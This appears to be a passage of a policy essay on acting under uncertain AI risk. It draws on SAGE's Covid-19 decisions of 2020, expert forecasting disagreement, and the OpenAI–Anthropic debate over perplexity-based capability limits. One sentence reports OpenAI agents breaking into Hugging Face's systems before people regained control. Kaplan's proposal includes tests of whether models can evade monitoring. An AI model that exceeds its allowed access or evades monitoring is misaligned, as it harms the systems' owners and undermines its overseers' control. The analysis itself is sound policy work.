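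A forecaster could also rely on theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much rarer the large ones are. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more. These differences remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

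Past accuracy cannot show which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1 per cent, and so would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Showing that the first was better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make forecasts about it.

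A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer part of the objection in a note that places the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Many people would accept that principle, but it is political, and a minister could put the burden on the companies instead without making a forecasting error.

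Someone who refuses to put a number on the risk but calls it "negligible" has still made an estimate, in a form that is harder to question.

The disagreement also matters less for some decisions than for others. Suppose ministers think a measure would be worth its cost if the chance of extinction were above 0.1 per cent. Both medians from the tournament, 0.38 and 3 per cent, support that measure. Neither supports a measure that would be worth its cost only above 10 per cent. The choice between the two groups matters for measures whose break-even point lies between the two medians. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the true figure may lie outside both groups' estimates.

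They recommend policies that suit many estimates of the risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader added that such policies should also do some good if the risk is high, which seems necessary because a policy that would be useless in a catastrophe suits only the lower estimates.

### Eighteen meetings about a virus

Britain had to choose between acting and waiting in early 2020, and it kept good records of the decision. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises the British government in a crisis. Evans read the minutes of its 18 meetings between 22 January and 23 March, and transcripts of ten government press conferences, to compare what the advisers knew on each date with what ministers did.

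| Date in 2020 | Confirmed UK cases | What SAGE said |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | None | It might not need to meet again |
| 4 February | 2 | Accurate estimates would take weeks after widespread outbreaks began |
| 25 February | 13 | Confidence in the models was low, and more work was unlikely to change the results soon |
| 3 March | 51 | The virus was very probably spreading within Britain |
| 5 March | 114 | Science gave no grounds yet for moving beyond containment |
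| 10 March | 373 | The true number was probably 5,000 to 10,000 |
| 13 March | 797 | Households with symptoms should isolate as soon as practicable |
| 16 March | 1,543 | More social distancing should begin as soon as possible |
| 18 March | 2,626 | Schools should close |
| 23 March | 6,650 | People needed to reduce contact further |

The prime minister announced the lockdown on the evening of the last meeting. Once SAGE made firm recommendations, ministers acted within days, so Evans asks why SAGE took until the middle of March to make them.

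Evans argues that both scientists and ministers wanted too much certainty. Predicting how an epidemic will spread has much higher externality than counting cases, because it relies on many more assumptions. SAGE's modellers had said in early February that they could make such predictions accurately only after widespread outbreaks had begun. Waiting for accurate predictions therefore meant giving up the chance to act before outbreaks were widespread. On 27 February SAGE described a realistic worst case in which 80 per cent of people caught the virus and 1 per cent of those died. The minutes did not include the resulting number of deaths, which Evans calculated as 480,000.

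The wording of the minutes supports him. On 5 March SAGE found "currently no scientific grounds for moving away from containment", and treated this as a reason to wait. On 13 March it found no strong scientific grounds either to hurry or to delay some of the measures, but favoured acting sooner. The advisers had more data by then, but they had also changed how they responded when the evidence was inconclusive. Evans asks whether they could have reasoned this way on 3 March. Confirmed cases rose thirtyfold in the 13 days after that date.

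SAGE might also have made better use of information about expert disagreement. In a paper dated 17 February, its modelling group reported that some members thought sustained spread within Britain was a realistic possibility in the coming weeks, while others thought it was more likely and might already have started. Under its official guidance, SAGE should say whether all, most, some or few experts agree, and why they differ. But the minutes of its next meeting focus on how to detect an epidemic reliably before considering measures to slow it.

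Evans identifies three points at which people could have acted differently:

- **In the political phase**, ministers could have asked a better question. If they wanted above all to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, they could have asked how cases might grow under different scenarios and how dangerous each would be.
- **In the technical phase**, SAGE could have included more public health specialists and social scientists. Its members would have followed the same scientific norms, but concentrated on the risks of different errors instead of on reaching certainty.
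- **In public**, ministers could have admitted that the science was too uncertain to settle the matter, and defended listening to experts anyway because of how experts work. This is elective modernism applied to a press conference.

Evans cannot say what the advisers told ministers privately, because he did not interview them. He thought it wrong to take up their time during the second wave. He also studied a case in which waiting turned out badly, which cannot show how often governments would waste money or restrict people needlessly if they always acted on early evidence.

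### When advisers may say what to do

In *Science and policy in extremis*, the philosopher Birch (2021) examines the same minutes but thinks SAGE was cautious enough and was guarding against the wrong danger. Its members feared that suppressing the virus completely in spring would lead to a disastrous wave in autumn, so on 9 March they described a limited set of measures as "ideal".

This advice rested on a single set of planning assumptions called the reasonable worst case. The assumptions were pessimistic about vaccines and testing but optimistic about the virus. SAGE assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others, although one published estimate was 2.7 and another was 4.7 to 6.6. The advice changed on 16 March, after modellers at Imperial College London considered closing schools for about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. Birch found no evidence that SAGE had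 previously treated this as a realistic option.

If Birch is right, a greater willingness to act on weak evidence would not have been enough, because SAGE might have introduced the wrong measures sooner. But the two explanations are compatible, since the wish for certainty helps explain why the advisers waited, and the single scenario helps explain why they preferred moderate measures.

Birch's criticism applies to AI because planners often assume that a plan for the worst case will also work in milder ones. For example, a government might move all advanced AI work into one secret laboratory to prevent anyone from stealing a dangerous model. If theft was never the main danger, the government will have put a powerful technology in very few hands for no benefit. A panel should show ministers how each plan would perform in several futures, including some in which safety research succeeds.

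Birch also distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which sets out options and their likely effects, from "normatively heavy" advice, which recommends one. He wants advisers to give only light advice in normal times. Choosing between overwhelmed hospitals and closed schools requires both scientific facts and value judgements. If advisers make the choice and ministers say they followed the science, voters have nobody to hold responsible.

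Birch allows an exception in a grave emergency. Advisers may recommend one policy if they have good reason to think it the best way to avert a catastrophe, if listing options would not reliably lead ministers to choose it, and if the catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh the loss of accountability. On 21 September 2020, SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of five measures, and they adopted one, advice to work from home. Birch thinks ministers would have found it harder to avoid a plain recommendation to adopt all five. He also wants advisers who make such recommendations to say in what circumstances ministers would come to regret following them.

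An AI panel could not currently use this exception. Its members disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, so they can hardly claim as a group to know how best to avert one. A member who is convinced may still say so publicly, in the political phase.

Ministers can also interfere with the assumptions. In the summer of 2020 they agreed a new worst case with the advisers, in which unspecified measures would stop infections from rising in mid-September. The government did not take effective measures, and infections kept rising until a second lockdown. An AI panel that depended on companies for information could make a similar mistake by letting the companies add to its worst case an assumption that their safeguards will work.

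### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may pass rules that do not work or do harm, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restrictions on AI development, accept that "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late".

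Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that AI companies could call for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They still want governments to use evidence, and they recommend starting with rules that produce it, for example by making companies document their models and report problems.

This is good advice, because both sides of the argument about AI risk should want to know what happens inside the companies. But it does not remove the dilemma, because a government can learn from a reporting rule that something has gone wrong, but the rule does not prevent it. The warning can also become an excuse if campaigners treat every request for evidence as a delaying tactic.

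An owl could help to tell reasonable requests for more evidence from tactical ones. Someone who asks in good faith should be able to say what evidence would be enough, when it could arrive, and how to collect it. SAGE's modellers said when their evidence would arrive, and ministers who heard that it would come weeks after an outbreak could have recognised that waiting for it was a decision.

### How quickly an AI report ages

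Evidence about AI also goes out of date while governments wait for more. The 2026 report appeared in February, and three of its statements about what AI could do look different at the end of the year.

The writers cited AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as a sign of its progress in mathematics. By the end of November, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, lists the proof among the reasons for that autumn's mixture of fear and excitement.

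The report's figure of 30 minutes for the software tasks that AI agents usually complete is also out of date. Its evidence ends in early December 2025. If task length kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 100 minutes a year later (30 × 2<sup>12/7</sup> ≈ 98), so a reader who quoted 30 minutes in December 2026 would be wrong by a factor of three. The seven-month doubling time is an average over six years and probably understates the recent pace. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best score on an index that combines many tests grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

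The statement that "current" systems could not cause a loss of control is dated in another way. It may still be true, since people regained control of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. But it described the models of 2025, and the agents did things that a reader of the February report might not have expected so soon. Reports should always give a date when they describe what "current" systems can do.

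Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4 by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A report that compared two models by their MMLU scores today would show hardly any difference between them, even if their abilities differed widely.

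Other parts of the report stay useful for longer. A minister can still use its account of why experts disagree about loss of control, because those experts still disagree about the same capabilities, tendencies and opportunities. Panels could update the capability figures every few months and the explanations in a yearly report.

### Companies propose the limit and the yardstick

While governments waited, AI companies began to design their own limits. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's private measurements of how well its models predict text in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and proposed using them to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits and cross each one only once people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on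 how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by real text. Developers calculate it from the loss, which is based on the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that the model gave to each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

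If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to write code, solve problems and behave as an assistant.

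Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve but objected to basing a limit on loss, mainly because it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four of OpenAI's models.

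| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. He would combine a capability score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies.

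Two outside analyses suggest that OpenAI's measure is flawed but not useless. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some real words a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended. Larsen and his colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable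 third party judges compliance, and note that Pachocki did not name one.

This went well as a technical argument. Pachocki listed weaknesses in his proposal, including that it leaves out everything after pretraining, and he gave competitors useful information by publishing his figures. A rival and several outsiders tested the idea within two weeks, and anyone can follow their reasoning.

The choice of measure determines which models a limit would stop, and the people making the proposals work for companies that build those models. OpenAI proposed a figure that it calculates on its own data. Kaplan's scores came from Anthropic's internal version of a public index. This is a problem even if neither acted in bad faith, because a company knows most about the measures it already uses and may not notice that they suit its own way of building models.

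The same companies were also setting rules for themselves. Landymore reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. A company can take these precautions alone, and the public may well benefit. But how far AI should be allowed to outpace human oversight is a political question. A government could ask an independent panel which measurements best predict dangerous abilities, and then let elected politicians choose the limit. Without such a panel, ministers would have to compare the claims of two competitors.

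### What a report of "no consensus" can offer

A panel that tells ministers only that experts disagree gives them little help. Evans says the British government should have asked SAGE for the range of views, how confidently people held each one, and what would follow from accepting it. An owl would also report each view's standing among specialists. A minority whose arguments other researchers still answer deserves more attention than a minority of the same size whose arguments they refuted years ago.

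In February 2020, some modellers in the British government's own expert group thought Covid-19 might already be spreading in Britain, and nobody had refuted them. Even without knowing whether the modellers were right, ministers needed to know that several qualified people held this view, that the data could not yet settle it, and that if it was correct, every week of waiting would do great harm.

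For AI, ministers could compare the consequences of being wrong in each direction before anyone agrees on a probability. The entries below are illustrations, and a real panel would try to quantify them.

| Decision | If the danger proves small | If the danger proves large |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies report serious incidents and admit auditors | Companies waste some time and money | The government gets an earlier warning, but no direct protection |
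| Limit the capability of new models for a year | Patients wait longer for some medicines, and companies lose business | Researchers gain a year to improve safeguards |
| Wait until experts agree | The country avoids both costs | Safeguards may arrive after the harm |

The reporting rule is the easiest to justify, because even someone who expects no catastrophe could accept the burden it imposes. Either imposing the limit or declining to impose it could turn out to be a mistake, so a government should tell voters which mistake it has decided to risk.

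Ministers can also agree in advance on what would change their minds. SAGE suggested something like this on 18 February 2020, when it recommended trigger points for moving beyond containment. But the data reached the modellers five to seven days late, and official figures may have missed more than nine cases in ten. A trigger is useful only if people can tell in time that it has been reached. For AI, the first sign of danger is likely to appear in a model that a company has not released, so a government that relies on triggers would need the reporting rule first.
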